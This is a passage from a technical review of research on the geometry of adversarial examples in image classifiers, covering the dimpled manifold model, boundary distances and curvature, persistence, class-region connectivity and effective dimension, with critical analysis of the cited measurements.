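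They argued against the view that linearity by itself causes adversarial examples. As a counterexample, they made 100×100-pixel images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. The smallest change that altered its label turned the black half grey and then white, which changes the label for a person too. The classifier had no adversarial examples, even though its boundary was linear and the images had 10,000 dimensions, because the boundary had not tilted.

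Tanay and Griffin attribute to overfitting the fact that training can tilt a boundary even when nothing is gained by it. In their experiments with support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, the boundary tilted along directions in which the images vary little when the penalty on complicated solutions was too weak.

### The dimpled boundary

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a curved version and a different reason for it. Their basic example is a flat sheet at height z = 0.5 inside a three-dimensional cube, with clusters of red and blue training points arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. In a revised version of the paper, they trained a network on this dataset and plotted its boundary. It was a nearly horizontal surface that stayed very close to the whole sheet, with shallow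 dimples that passed just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. Most people would instead expect vertical walls along the edges of the squares.

A small formula shows how such a boundary works. Let the score be

f(x, y, z) = a(z − 0.5) + g(x, y),

with g = 1 in the middle of a red cluster and g = −1 in the middle of a blue one. On the sheet the first term vanishes, so the labels there don't depend on a. The boundary runs at height 0.5 − g/a, and with a = 100 it is 0.01 below the red clusters and 0.01 above the blue ones. The steeper the score in the vertical direction, the shallower the dimples. If g were a linear function, this would be boundary tilting.

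Shamir and colleagues attribute the shape to how training moves the boundary. The boundary starts in a random position and may pass well above the sheet in some region. The blue points there are already on the correct side, but the red ones are not, so training pushes the boundary down at the red points. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pushes it up at the blue points. Nearly all of these pushes go towards the sheet, so the boundary first clings to the data and forms dimples later. A steep vertical slope helps with the second phase, because shallow dimples need only gentle bends.

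The model can also explain some effects of adversarial training. Training on shifted images deepens the dimples, so the boundary must turn more sharply between neighbouring clusters and may miss small ones altogether. This is consistent with the lower accuracy of adversarially trained networks on clean images. Once the dimples are deep, the shortest path across the boundary runs partly along the sheet, so the adversarial changes begin to resemble the target class.

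The 2021 version of the paper lists three testable claims: natural images lie on a sheet of much lower dimension than pixel space, the decision boundary passes very close to this sheet, and the classifier's confidence changes steeply in a direction roughly perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues treat the first claim as common knowledge. They regard the second as equivalent to the fact that almost every image has an adversarial example nearby, so it restates what the model is supposed to explain. Their main experiments therefore test the third. The revised version replaces the list with two claims, one about the phases of clinging and dimpling and one about the steep perpendicular slope. The evidence for the phases on real images comes from a CIFAR-10 network trained to tell even-numbered classes from odd-numbered ones. The average distance from 100 images to its boundary fell during the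 first rounds of training and then stayed roughly constant.

### Changes along the sheet and changes off it

Testing whether the slope is perpendicular to the sheet requires knowing where the sheet is, so Shamir and colleagues first made artificial sheets of dimension 128 in a space of 3,072 dimensions. They trained networks on points from these sheets, took one attack step from each point in a fresh set, and divided the length of the step by the length of its part along the sheet. A random step would give a ratio of about √(3,072/128) = 4.9. On two kinds of curved sheet the average ratios were 33 and 18, so the steps were much closer to perpendicular than random steps would be. On a flat sheet with a linear division between the classes, the ratio was 1.0001, which means the steps ran almost entirely along the sheet.

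Nobody knows the exact sheet for photographs, so the group approximated it with autoencoders. In an autoencoder, one network compresses an image into a short code of k numbers, and another turns the code back into an image. Slightly changing each of the k numbers in turn and decoding the result gives k directions in pixel space. Together, these directions span a flat approximation to the sheet near the image. The group trained the autoencoder only on planes and cars for CIFAR-10, and only on goldfish and white sharks for ImageNet.

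They then attacked each image three times: with no restriction, with every step confined to the sheet's directions, and with every step confined to the directions perpendicular to the sheet. The table gives the mean L2 distances at which the label changed. Its last two columns compare the distance along the sheet with the unrestricted distance, first as measured and then as expected if the boundary were flat and faced in a random direction.

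| Dataset | k | Unrestricted | Along the sheet | Off the sheet | Along ÷ unrestricted | Same ratio, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 1.05 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 0.305 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.849 | 0.152 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Restricting an attack to directions off the sheet barely lengthens the change it must make to an image, while restricting it to the sheet makes the change four to six times longer. Along the sheet, the attack turned a 7 into a 9 by closing its top into a loop, and gave a plane the shape and colours of a bird. Off the sheet, it added faint clouds of noise around the object.

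The random-direction column follows from the flat-boundary formula. If the boundary's normal points in a random direction, only a fraction k/D of its squared length lies along the sheet on average, so an attack confined to the sheet has to go √(D/k) times as far as an unrestricted attack. The measured ratios are in the same range, except for CIFAR-10's, which is higher. They count against the picture of vertical walls, which would give a ratio of 1. However, they are not evidence that networks turn their boundaries parallel to the sheet. Thousands of directions lead off the sheet and few run along it, so codimension alone would give a randomly oriented boundary much the same distances.

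A second measurement has the same problem. Shamir and colleagues split each unrestricted adversarial change into parts along and off the sheet, then divided the size of the whole change by the size of the part along the sheet. The ratio was 3.68 for MNIST, 5.59 for CIFAR-10 and 5.5 for ImageNet, and again only CIFAR-10 exceeded the value for a random direction. The part along the sheet accounted for 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in score. These small shares add little evidence beyond the ratios, because for any change straight along the normal of a flat boundary, the share equals one divided by the ratio squared, which here gives 7%, 3% and 3%.

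In the model's defence, a poor estimate of the sheet could hide a real preference for perpendicular changes. If the k directions are partly wrong, even a perfectly perpendicular change will look random relative to them, and the preference was strong on the artificial sheets, where the directions were exact. One reason to doubt the estimate is that a CIFAR-10 image lay on average 7.88 from its autoencoded version, 26 times the distance to the decision boundary. (The paper also gives a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would correspond to about 0.55 if it is an average over colour values, still more than the 0.30 to the boundary.) Shamir and colleagues use only the sheet's directions, but they take these from the autoencoded image, not the photograph. The distances along the sheet are also rough, because the attack along it took steps ten times longer than the other attacks did. On CIFAR-10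 each step was 1.2 long, so the true distance may be well below 1.87.

The model's explanation for why adversarial changes look like noise is weaker. Shamir and colleagues first attribute the noise to movement perpendicular to the sheet. In an appendix, they give the more ordinary reason that L∞ attacks enlarge the tiny changes in the background until they are as big as the important ones. L2 attacks don't, and their changes follow the outline of the object.

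Later theory is also hard to reconcile with the flat-sheet result. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that training on data from a flat subspace leaves the network with a large slope perpendicular to it, and that the slope is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. In plain gradient descent, each step adds multiples of the training images to the weights of the first layer. Images in a flat subspace have no perpendicular part, so the perpendicular part of those weights keeps its random starting value. As a result, the shortest path to the boundary can lead off the sheet without training having bent the boundary. Yet in the flat experiment of Shamir and colleagues, the attack steps hardly left the sheet. A difference in the networks' starting weights or in the training procedure might explain the conflict.

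### Errors on the sheet

Adversarial examples can also lie on the data manifold, as they do on the concentric spheres. Shamir and colleagues cite Stutz and colleagues (2019), who found that the usual adversarial examples lie off the manifold and argued that those on it are generalization errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on ordinary test images. Training on more photographs should reduce the errors on the manifold but not those off it, because photographs lie on the manifold and correct the boundary only there.

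The dimpled model allows both kinds. An attack confined to the sheet still succeeded on real images, but it required larger changes, which added features resembling the other class. The model cannot treat the spheres as a typical case, because a 499-dimensional sphere in 500 dimensions leaves only one direction off the sheet, and moving in that direction helps an attack little.

### Dimples or features

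An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) is harder to reconcile with this picture. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, then altered every training image slightly so that the network classified it as another class, such as birds as cats and cats as deer. They then trained a new network on the altered images with these wrong labels. To a person, every image labelled "cat" in this training set still looked like a bird, yet the new network correctly labelled a large share of the real cats in ordinary test images.

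Ilyas and colleagues concluded that images contain features that predict the class but can be reversed by a tiny change. The first network used such features, the attack added cat features to pictures of birds, and the second network learned them. Tanay and Griffin's two directions show how such a feature could work. If z still has a standard deviation of 0.001 but averages 0.002 for cats and −0.002 for dogs, a classifier that uses only z is right 97.7% of the time, and a change of about 0.002 reverses its answer. Tilting the boundary towards this z can raise accuracy, so training can favour the tilt. Tanay and Griffin had already distinguished adversarial examples that come with a gain in accuracy from those caused by a tilt that doesn't improve it.

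Shamir and colleagues offer a purely geometrical account. Let the original images lie at height 0, and let the first network's boundary run at −ε below the cats and +ε above the birds. The attack moves cats down to −2ε, where they count as deer, and birds up to +2ε, where they count as cats. The second network has to separate these new positions. If its dimples also have depth ε, its boundary runs at −ε below the cats' original positions and at +ε above the birds'. This is the same as the first network's boundary, so an ordinary cat at height 0 lies on the correct side of it.

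The account depends on the dimples being shallow enough, since the second network would label the original images wrongly if they were more than 2ε deep. It also has to explain why the dimples extend to cats that neither network has seen. Training cats and test cats must share something that determines which way the boundary bends in both networks, and it is hard to see how that differs from a predictive feature. Shamir and colleagues say the two explanations need not conflict, but the two differ about unaltered photographs. If the features view is right, cats and birds already differ slightly in the directions that attacks use, whereas on a strict reading of the dimpled model they are all at height 0 and do not differ in those directions.

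Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another with a different design, which also points to this conclusion. Shamir and colleagues call this transfer the main remaining mystery for their model and hope that the common shape of the sheet will explain it. But if training leaves the directions off the sheet largely unconstrained, there is little reason to expect two networks to agree there, whereas predictive features would be available to both. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, a 2026 paper on attacks, asserts that the parts of a change that leave the manifold are specific to one network and do not transfer.

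Recent work has tested ideas related to the dimpled model more often than the model itself. *GeoDetect* (2026) studied networks that process images and text together, and found that adversarial images produce internal representations with unusually large components in directions that clean images rarely use. This resembles leaving the sheet, but it happens in the network's internal space, and a change that stays on the sheet of photographs in pixel space might also produce such components. A more direct test would force a network's slopes to lie along the sheet and see whether the boundary moves away. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a training objective for aligning the slopes in this way, using a sheet from the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, though the paper is about attacks that reconstruct training data. If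 the boundary stayed in the same place on the sheet, the mean distance to it on CIFAR-10 should rise from 0.30 towards the distance along the sheet, which Shamir and colleagues put at 1.87.

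## Distances to the boundary measured around 100 images

The mean distance of 0.30 that Shamir's group measured on CIFAR-10 describes only the nearest boundary point their attack found for each image. The boundary could come that close at a single spot or over a wide area. Szegedy's group had suggested that errors lie in small, isolated pockets, and other researchers attributed them to sharp protrusions of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues tested both ideas by measuring the distance in many directions from the same image.

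### Fifty perpendicular directions

For each image x, an optimizer searches for the shortest change δ that makes a wrong class outscore the correct one and keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. To do so, it minimizes

1/L(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖₂,

where L is the ordinary training loss for the correct class and λ is a weight that a binary search adjusts. The result, δ₁, leads to the nearest boundary point the optimizer can find. The search then starts again with the extra condition that the new change be perpendicular to δ₁. The third change must be perpendicular to both δ₁ and δ₂, and so on up to δ₅₀.

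The first m changes are the axes of an m-dimensional subspace, a flat slice of pixel space centred on the image. To locate the boundary in directions between these axes, Paiton's group drew 100 random directions in each subspace by adding up the axes with Gaussian weights. They then used a binary search along each direction to find where the label changes.

The images were 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs, ten per class, all correctly labelled by the networks under study. The networks were ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version. The adversarial training used image changes of length up to 0.5.

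An appendix to the paper gives the distances for one such pair as accuracies at different lengths of change. Dividing these by the clean accuracy (95.25% for the ordinary network, 90.83% for the adversarially trained one) gives the number of images, out of 100, whose boundary is farther away than each length:

| Boundary farther than | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 2nd | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 2nd | Adversarially trained, 10th |
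|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 66 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 93 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 19 |

For the ordinary network, about half of the images are within 0.1 of a boundary. Even along the tenth direction, the boundary is within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images. The distance keeps growing up to the fiftieth direction, but more and more slowly.

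A person would begin to notice the changes at about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one. What a person notices depends on more than the length of the change. After a change of length 1.12, one ship could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse was still plainly a horse after a change of length 1.2.

### More directions than a flat boundary allows

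Finding 50 short perpendicular routes is surprising. If the boundary between two classes were flat, the first change would run along its normal, and no direction perpendicular to that would reach the boundary. In a linear classifier with ten classes, each region has at most nine faces, so an exact search would find at most nine directions (ignoring the walls of the cube).

An inexact search could find more mutually perpendicular directions that reach a flat boundary, but only if it missed a much shorter route. If ten such directions all reach the boundary at a distance of 0.2, the boundary is at most 0.2/√10, or about 0.06, from the image.

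The near boundary must therefore bend around the image in some directions. Suppose its nearest point is 0.1 away and it also crosses a perpendicular direction at 0.2. If the boundary is a circular arc in the plane of these two directions, its radius is 0.25, which makes it a very tight curve on the scale of pixel space.

Paiton's group found that the distance to the boundary usually changed little between the axes as well. For one image, the mean distance in random directions within its 50-dimensional subspace was 0.093. In a few cases, the boundary was much farther away between two axes than along either of them. The group concludes that the near boundary is broad and continuous, which is evidence against both the isolated pockets and the spikes.

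I find the evidence strong along the 50 axes and weaker between them. The group counted a random direction only if its boundary point lay inside the pixel range, which left as few as 40% of the directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Distant boundary points are more likely to fall outside the range, so excluding points there makes the boundary look closer than it is. Even with a flat boundary, half of the directions would be excluded because they lead away from it.

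The problem was worse on MNIST, where most pixels are already fully black or white. In six-dimensional subspaces, the ordinary network's boundary was out of range in 90% of directions. The optimizer also found fewer than 30 perpendicular changes for more than 95% of the digits.

The distances along the axes have the opposite bias because they are upper bounds. The optimizer may miss the shortest change. The search is also greedy, fixing each direction before finding the next, so a different choice of δ₁ might lead to a set of 50 changes that is shorter overall.

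### Random subspaces

If the 50 directions are random, the boundary is much farther away. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how far an attack must go when it may choose the best change within a random m-dimensional subspace. For a flat boundary, the answer follows from the same ratio as for attacks confined to the sheet of natural images. The distance within the subspace is about

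√(D/m) × r,

where r is the distance to the boundary without any restriction.

For a CIFAR-10 image with r = 0.2, the estimated distance to the boundary is about 11 along a single random direction (m = 1) and about 1.6 within a random subspace of 50 dimensions. The single-direction estimate is rough because the distance varies a lot from line to line, and on half of all random lines the boundary is more than 16 away. The estimate is accurate for subspaces of 250 or more dimensions.

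The paper proves a similar result for curved boundaries, but under a strict condition. For r = 0.2 and m = 50, every circle that fits the boundary must have a radius of at least 61, which is more than the longest diagonal of the cube. A boundary that bends round the image with a radius of 0.25 is far from meeting this condition. Yet the estimate was still close when Fawzi's group tested it on four networks of the time, with 1,000 images each. For a CIFAR-10 network and random subspaces of about 31 dimensions, the measured distance averaged 1.10 times the prediction. For two ImageNet networks and subspaces with a hundredth of all dimensions, it averaged 1.04 times the prediction.

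Both sets of measurements make sense if the boundary bends sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. A random subspace contains only a small part of the sharply curved directions, whereas Paiton searched for directions in which the boundary is close. With r = 0.1, the nearest boundary in a random 50-dimensional subspace should be about 0.8 away, while in the chosen subspace it is usually within 0.25 along ten perpendicular directions.

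*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) extends the estimate to other norms by letting an attack alter only a random selection of an image's colour values. The attack's success depends on ε(m/D)^(1/q), where ε is the largest change allowed in the Lp norm, m is the number of values the attack may alter out of a total of D, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L2 this gives the same square root. For L∞, an attack restricted to half of the values needs twice the ε.

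### Which way the boundary bends

To measure how a boundary bends at a point, we can cut it with a plane that contains the normal and one direction v along the surface. The cut is a curve, and its curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits it best at that point. If v has length 1, the size of the curvature is |vᵀHv| / ‖∇F‖₂, where F is the difference between the two class scores, ∇F is its gradient and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of 3,071 mutually perpendicular directions along the surface. They include the largest and smallest curvatures at that point.

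Paiton's group treat curvature as positive where the boundary bends around the image, like the inside of a bowl, and negative where it bends away, so that the rival class bulges towards the image. Positive curvature is limited at the boundary point nearest the image. If the circle that fits the boundary there had a radius smaller than the distance to the image, another part of the boundary would be closer.

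Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the principal curvatures near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks. Most were close to zero, a few were large, and the negative ones outweighed the positive ones. (The text reports a negative average near natural images, but one of its tables lists positive averages for 97% and 94% of them. The paper's definitions and its algorithm subtract the two scores in opposite orders, which would explain the contradiction. Either way, the boundary bends away from the image on average.)

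The sharply curved directions were largely the same for different images. The group extracted 200 shared directions from 100 training images. For the two networks, 64% and 60% of the length of adversarial changes lay within these directions, compared with 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two photographs. Noise confined to these directions also changed far more labels than equally strong noise in the remaining directions.

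Paiton's group made similar measurements on 50 images, at ten boundary points each. They replaced the networks' rectified linear units with smooth ones, because a boundary made of flat pieces has no second derivatives to measure. Every boundary point had curvatures of both signs, and for the ordinary network the average was again mostly negative. Curvature was much stronger in the chosen subspaces than in random ones, and stronger at the boundary near an adversarial example than at one between two test images. A negative average is compatible with 50 short routes, because a few positive curvatures among 3,071 can bend the boundary around the image, and different routes may reach different rival classes.

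The two groups disagree about the formula for curvature. Paiton and colleagues tested earlier formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is one divided by the radius, and found large errors. For a formula from Poole and colleagues (2016), the errors are exactly what one extra zero among otherwise correct values would produce, and one extra zero is negligible among 3,072 values. The formula in a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, which also appears in the 2017 paper, omits a normalization and can be wrong by orders of magnitude. The older curvature magnitudes are therefore less reliable than the general pattern, which the new measurements support.

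### Persistence

The distance to the boundary depends only on the nearest boundary point, even if that point is atypical. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure based on noise instead. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and measure the share that keep the image's label. The image's γ-persistence is the largest σ up to which this share stays at or above γ, which they mostly set to 0.7. For a flat boundary at distance r, the noise formula from the sphere argument gives a 0.7-persistence of about 1.9r. A thin spike of another class's region near the image would shorten the distance but hardly affect the persistence.

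Adversarial images had much lower persistence than natural ones in most of the networks the group tested. For VGG16, an older ImageNet network, goldfinch photographs had an average persistence 13 times that of the adversarial images made from them, and for AlexNet the ratio was about three. In very simple MNIST networks, adversarial images had higher persistence than natural ones. In the most heavily regularized of these networks, adversarial images had a persistence of 12.22 and natural ones 1.92, because the attack had to alter the digits so much that they ended up deep inside the wrong region.

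Bell's group also followed the straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting". Persistence dropped abruptly at the boundary. If the boundary were flat, persistence would have fallen steadily to zero and risen again on the far side, because only half of the noisy copies keep their label at a flat boundary. The abrupt drop means that the goldfinch class fills well over half of the surroundings even at the boundary, so the boundary bends away from the photograph, which agrees with the negative curvatures.

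Very little curvature is enough for this effect, because noise moves an image along all the directions of the surface at once and their contributions add up. With D = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, an average curvature of −0.0034, equivalent to a circle with a radius of about 290, moves the boundary back by about 0.05 on average. This is half a standard deviation of the noise, so about 70% of the noisy copies of a boundary point fall on the photograph's side. A boundary can therefore look flat in almost every cross-section even when noise is much more likely to push images across it from one side than from the other.

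### What training changes

In measurements by Paiton's group, adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther from the images. It also flattened the boundary, strongly in the chosen subspaces but only slightly in random ones, where the boundary was already nearly flat.

The network's design affected the distances much less than adversarial training did. The two ordinary networks had almost the same distances. Among the adversarially trained ones, the WideResNet had somewhat larger distances than the ResNet-50. Both designs belong to the same family of convolutional networks, so the comparison does not cover very different designs such as vision transformers.

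Training also affects which classes lie across the boundary. Paiton and colleagues recorded the wrong label at the end of each of the 50 changes and calculated the entropy of these labels. Entropy is zero if all the labels are the same and rises as they spread more evenly over the other classes.

| Correct class | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | WideResNet, ordinary | WideResNet, adversarially trained |
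|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

In the ResNet-50, adversarial training increased the variety of nearby wrong classes for every class except bird and ship. The group interprets this as a weaker link between closeness in pixel space and similarity in meaning. In the WideResNet, variety rose for only six classes. It fell for cats, although it had risen sharply for them in the ResNet-50. I would not draw strong conclusions from the figures for single classes, since each class has only ten images. The changes to the images looked more meaningful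 after adversarial training. For example, ships that the network classified as cars had acquired shapes like wheels.

Bell's group directly tested the dimpled model on a simplified version of MNIST by forcing a network's slopes to lie along the sheet of images. They projected the digits onto a flat subspace built from 28 components, so that they knew the sheet exactly, and penalized slopes that point off it. The slopes then lay along the sheet even more closely than after adversarial training, but resistance to attack improved only slightly, far less than with adversarial training. The group does not call the network robust against the stronger of its two attacks. If steep slopes off the sheet were the main reason for the short distances, one would expect a larger gain.

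### Class regions in one piece

In their 2017 paper, Fawzi's group tested whether a boundary that comes close to nearly every image also cuts each class region into fragments. They looked for paths between images that a network gives the same label. Their method tries a straight line first. If the line leaves the class region, the method moves the line's midpoint to the nearest point with the right label, then repeats this on each half until every sampled point on the path has that label.

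They applied the method to CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, using 1,000 pairs of images of each of three kinds. The first kind paired two ordinary photographs from the same class. The second paired a photograph from the class with a photograph of something else, adversarially changed so that the network assigned it to that class. The third replaced the second photograph with random noise changed in the same way. The method found a path between the images every time, and the paths were nearly straight. The region for "puma", for example, seems to connect photographs of pumas with adversarial pictures of other things and with altered noise.

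The regions are not convex, though. A random mixture of two images from a region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports similar results for the ships in CIFAR-10. The straight line between two correctly classified test ships stayed in the ship region for 89% of pairs, and paths of several segments inside the region connected every pair.

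A region in one piece can still have a hole through it, as a ring does. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for such holes by joining four images of a class into a loop and trying to stretch a surface across it without leaving the region. Their program divides the surface into small patches and moves the corners that have the wrong label. It filled all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet networks, two of them vision transformers. With CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, it filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. The random networks needed an adjustment to produce more than one label, so training may not account for the whole difference.

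The program can miss small holes. It accepts a patch without looking inside once the corners have the right label and differ by no more than half a brightness level per colour value. In tests on a region with a known hole, it missed the hole when the radius was half that distance or less. For an image with 150,528 colour values, a difference of half a brightness level in every value is a distance of about 0.76. In the ImageNet network that Shamir's group attacked, the nearest boundary was only 0.149 away on average, so the program could miss a hole as narrow as a typical adversarial change.

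*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) discusses theorems that restrict the regions a network can form when none of its layers is wider than the input. These theorems do not apply to a ResNet-50, because its first layer turns the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image into more than 800,000.

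## How many dimensions a class region fills

Each class region of an ordinary network appears to be in one piece, and nearly every photograph lies very close to another region. Two papers have estimated how much of pixel space each region takes up, and both express the answer as a number of dimensions. Geometrically, a confident region has all the dimensions of pixel space, so the papers estimate an effective dimension. Their methods differ so much that their numbers don't mean the same thing.

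### Searching random slices

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) starts from a rule about flat shapes that extend forever. In D-dimensional space, two randomly oriented flat shapes of dimensions a and b typically meet if a + b ≥ D, and typically don't otherwise. In three-dimensional space, for example, a line and a plane (1 + 2 = 3) meet unless the line is exactly parallel to the plane, while two random lines (1 + 1 = 2) almost certainly miss each other.

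This rule can be used to find the dimension of a flat set that can't be seen directly. In three dimensions, if random lines hit the set, it is at least a plane. If random lines miss it but random planes hit it, it is a line. In D dimensions, if d* is the smallest dimension at which random slices hit the set, the set has dimension D − d*.

To apply this to a class region, Fort's group pick a training image from another class and draw d random directions through it, which span a d-dimensional slice of pixel space. An optimizer starts at the image and moves within the slice to maximize the probability of the target class. The group repeat the search ten times for each d with new images and directions, fit an S-shaped curve to the results, and read off d*, the value of d at which the curve reaches a probability of 50%.

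For a small residual network with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, d* was so low that all ten class regions had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072. A random slice of about 70 dimensions through any photograph was therefore enough to find a point that the network confidently classified as any chosen class. The search has no stated limits on colour values, so some of these points may lie outside the cube of valid images. The method also gave very high dimensions for a vision transformer.

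The search also worked when the directions followed the axes of pixel space, so that a d-dimensional slice changed only d randomly chosen colour values. It then needed somewhat more dimensions, but the increase was small compared with the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space.

Class regions are neither flat nor endless, so Fort's group adapt the rule using a 1988 theorem by Gordon. They project the region onto a unit sphere centred on the starting image. The Gaussian width w of this projection is the average, over random Gaussian vectors g, of the largest value of g·x for points x in the projection. The effective dimension is w². For an endless flat set, it equals the ordinary dimension. For a ball of radius R whose centre is a distance L from the starting image, it is about D(R/L)².

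A ball has all 3,072 dimensions, but if its radius is half the distance from the starting image to its centre, its effective dimension is only 768. To reach 3,000, the radius has to be 98.8% of that distance, so that the ball's surface almost touches the starting image. Fort's group describes the width as the number of directions in which a region is long relative to its distance. A region can therefore have a high effective dimension because it is large or because it is near the starting image.

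Short boundary distances alone would make low-dimensional slices succeed. If the nearest boundary is flat and 0.2 away, the shortest path to it within a random 70-dimensional slice is only about 1.3 long.

### A million images made from noise

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli collect a sample of images from the confident region and measure how the sample spreads out. (Fort and Ganguli also co-wrote the 2022 paper.) Each image starts as noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Gradient steps then raise the logarithm of the class probability until the probability passes 0.9. After each step, any value that has left the range is reset to the nearer of 0 and 1. The researchers produced a million images per class this way and applied two estimates of dimension.

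The participation ratio measures how evenly the variation of a sample is spread over perpendicular directions. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the principal axes of the sample, it is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

In three dimensions, variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 9/3 = 3. Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give 4/2 = 2. With variances of 10, 1 and 1, the sample still varies along all three directions, but the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction has most of the variance.

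The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. In d dimensions the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so in high dimensions a slightly larger ball holds many more points, and the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. The probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds μ is μ^−d. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first half of the time on a line, but only about once in a thousand times in ten dimensions. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed ratios.

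The number of samples required for the nearest-neighbour estimate grows exponentially with the dimension d. For the class regions, the estimate was still rising at a million images, roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, so the values are lower bounds. Estimating the dimension of the photographs took far fewer images.

| Network and images | Colour values | Participation ratio, region | Participation ratio, photographs | Neighbour estimate, region | Neighbour estimate, photographs |
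|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 | ≥ 500 | 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | ≥ 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | > 135,000 | 20 | ≥ 3,450 | 45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | > 130,000 | 20 | – | – |

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image and a text into two vectors and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them, so the group defined a text's region as all images whose cosine with that text is at least 0.6. The region of a meaningless text, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", had the same dimension as that of "a photo of a bedroom", within statistical error, and the samples from both looked like noise.

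Real photographs typically reach a cosine of only about 0.3 with a simple description of their content, and white noise reaches 0.25. A threshold of 0.6 therefore excludes nearly all photographs of cats from the CLIP region for cats. The images in that region match the text far better than any ordinary photograph does, so they provide little evidence of how CLIP would label an image near a photograph.

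The group conclude that each class region fills nearly all of image space, so every image must be close to every class. They call the gap between machine and human concepts exponential misalignment, since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. However, the ten CIFAR-10 regions can't each fill nearly all of the cube by volume. No two classes can both have a probability above 0.9 for the same image, so the ten confident regions don't overlap, and they fill at most a tenth of the cube each, on average.

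A class region can fill a small share of the cube and still be close to at least half of its points. If the region has a share μ of the volume, at least half of all points in the cube lie within 0.4 × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of it, however many dimensions the cube has. This distance is 0.51 for a region with a tenth of the volume and 1.9 for a region with a millionth. The bound follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, because applying Φ to each coordinate turns Gaussian values into uniform ones and shrinks distances by a factor of at least 2.5. But typical points of the cube are noise images, so the result gives no guarantee for photographs.

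### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore's group model a class region as a filled ellipsoid that extends in d directions and is flat in the remaining D − d. Its centre is a random point in the cube. For another random point in the cube, they derive an approximate mean squared distance of

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R_eff)².

Each coordinate of a random point has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between the point and the centre has a variance of 1/6 per coordinate. The ellipsoid doesn't reduce this difference in the D − d flat directions, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the difference is about √(d/6) long. The formula treats the ellipsoid there as a ball whose radius, R_eff, is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The second term is any part of that length outside the ball.

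The group drew the radii uniformly between 6 and 30. When d is small, the squared distance is about 500, close to the 512 between two random points. For the full-dimensional case they state a value of about 50, but the formula gives about 11. The mean square of the radii is (30³ − 6³)/(3 × 24) = 372, so R_eff is 19.3. Since √(3,072/6) = 22.6, the squared distance is (22.6 − 19.3)² = 3.3², or about 11.

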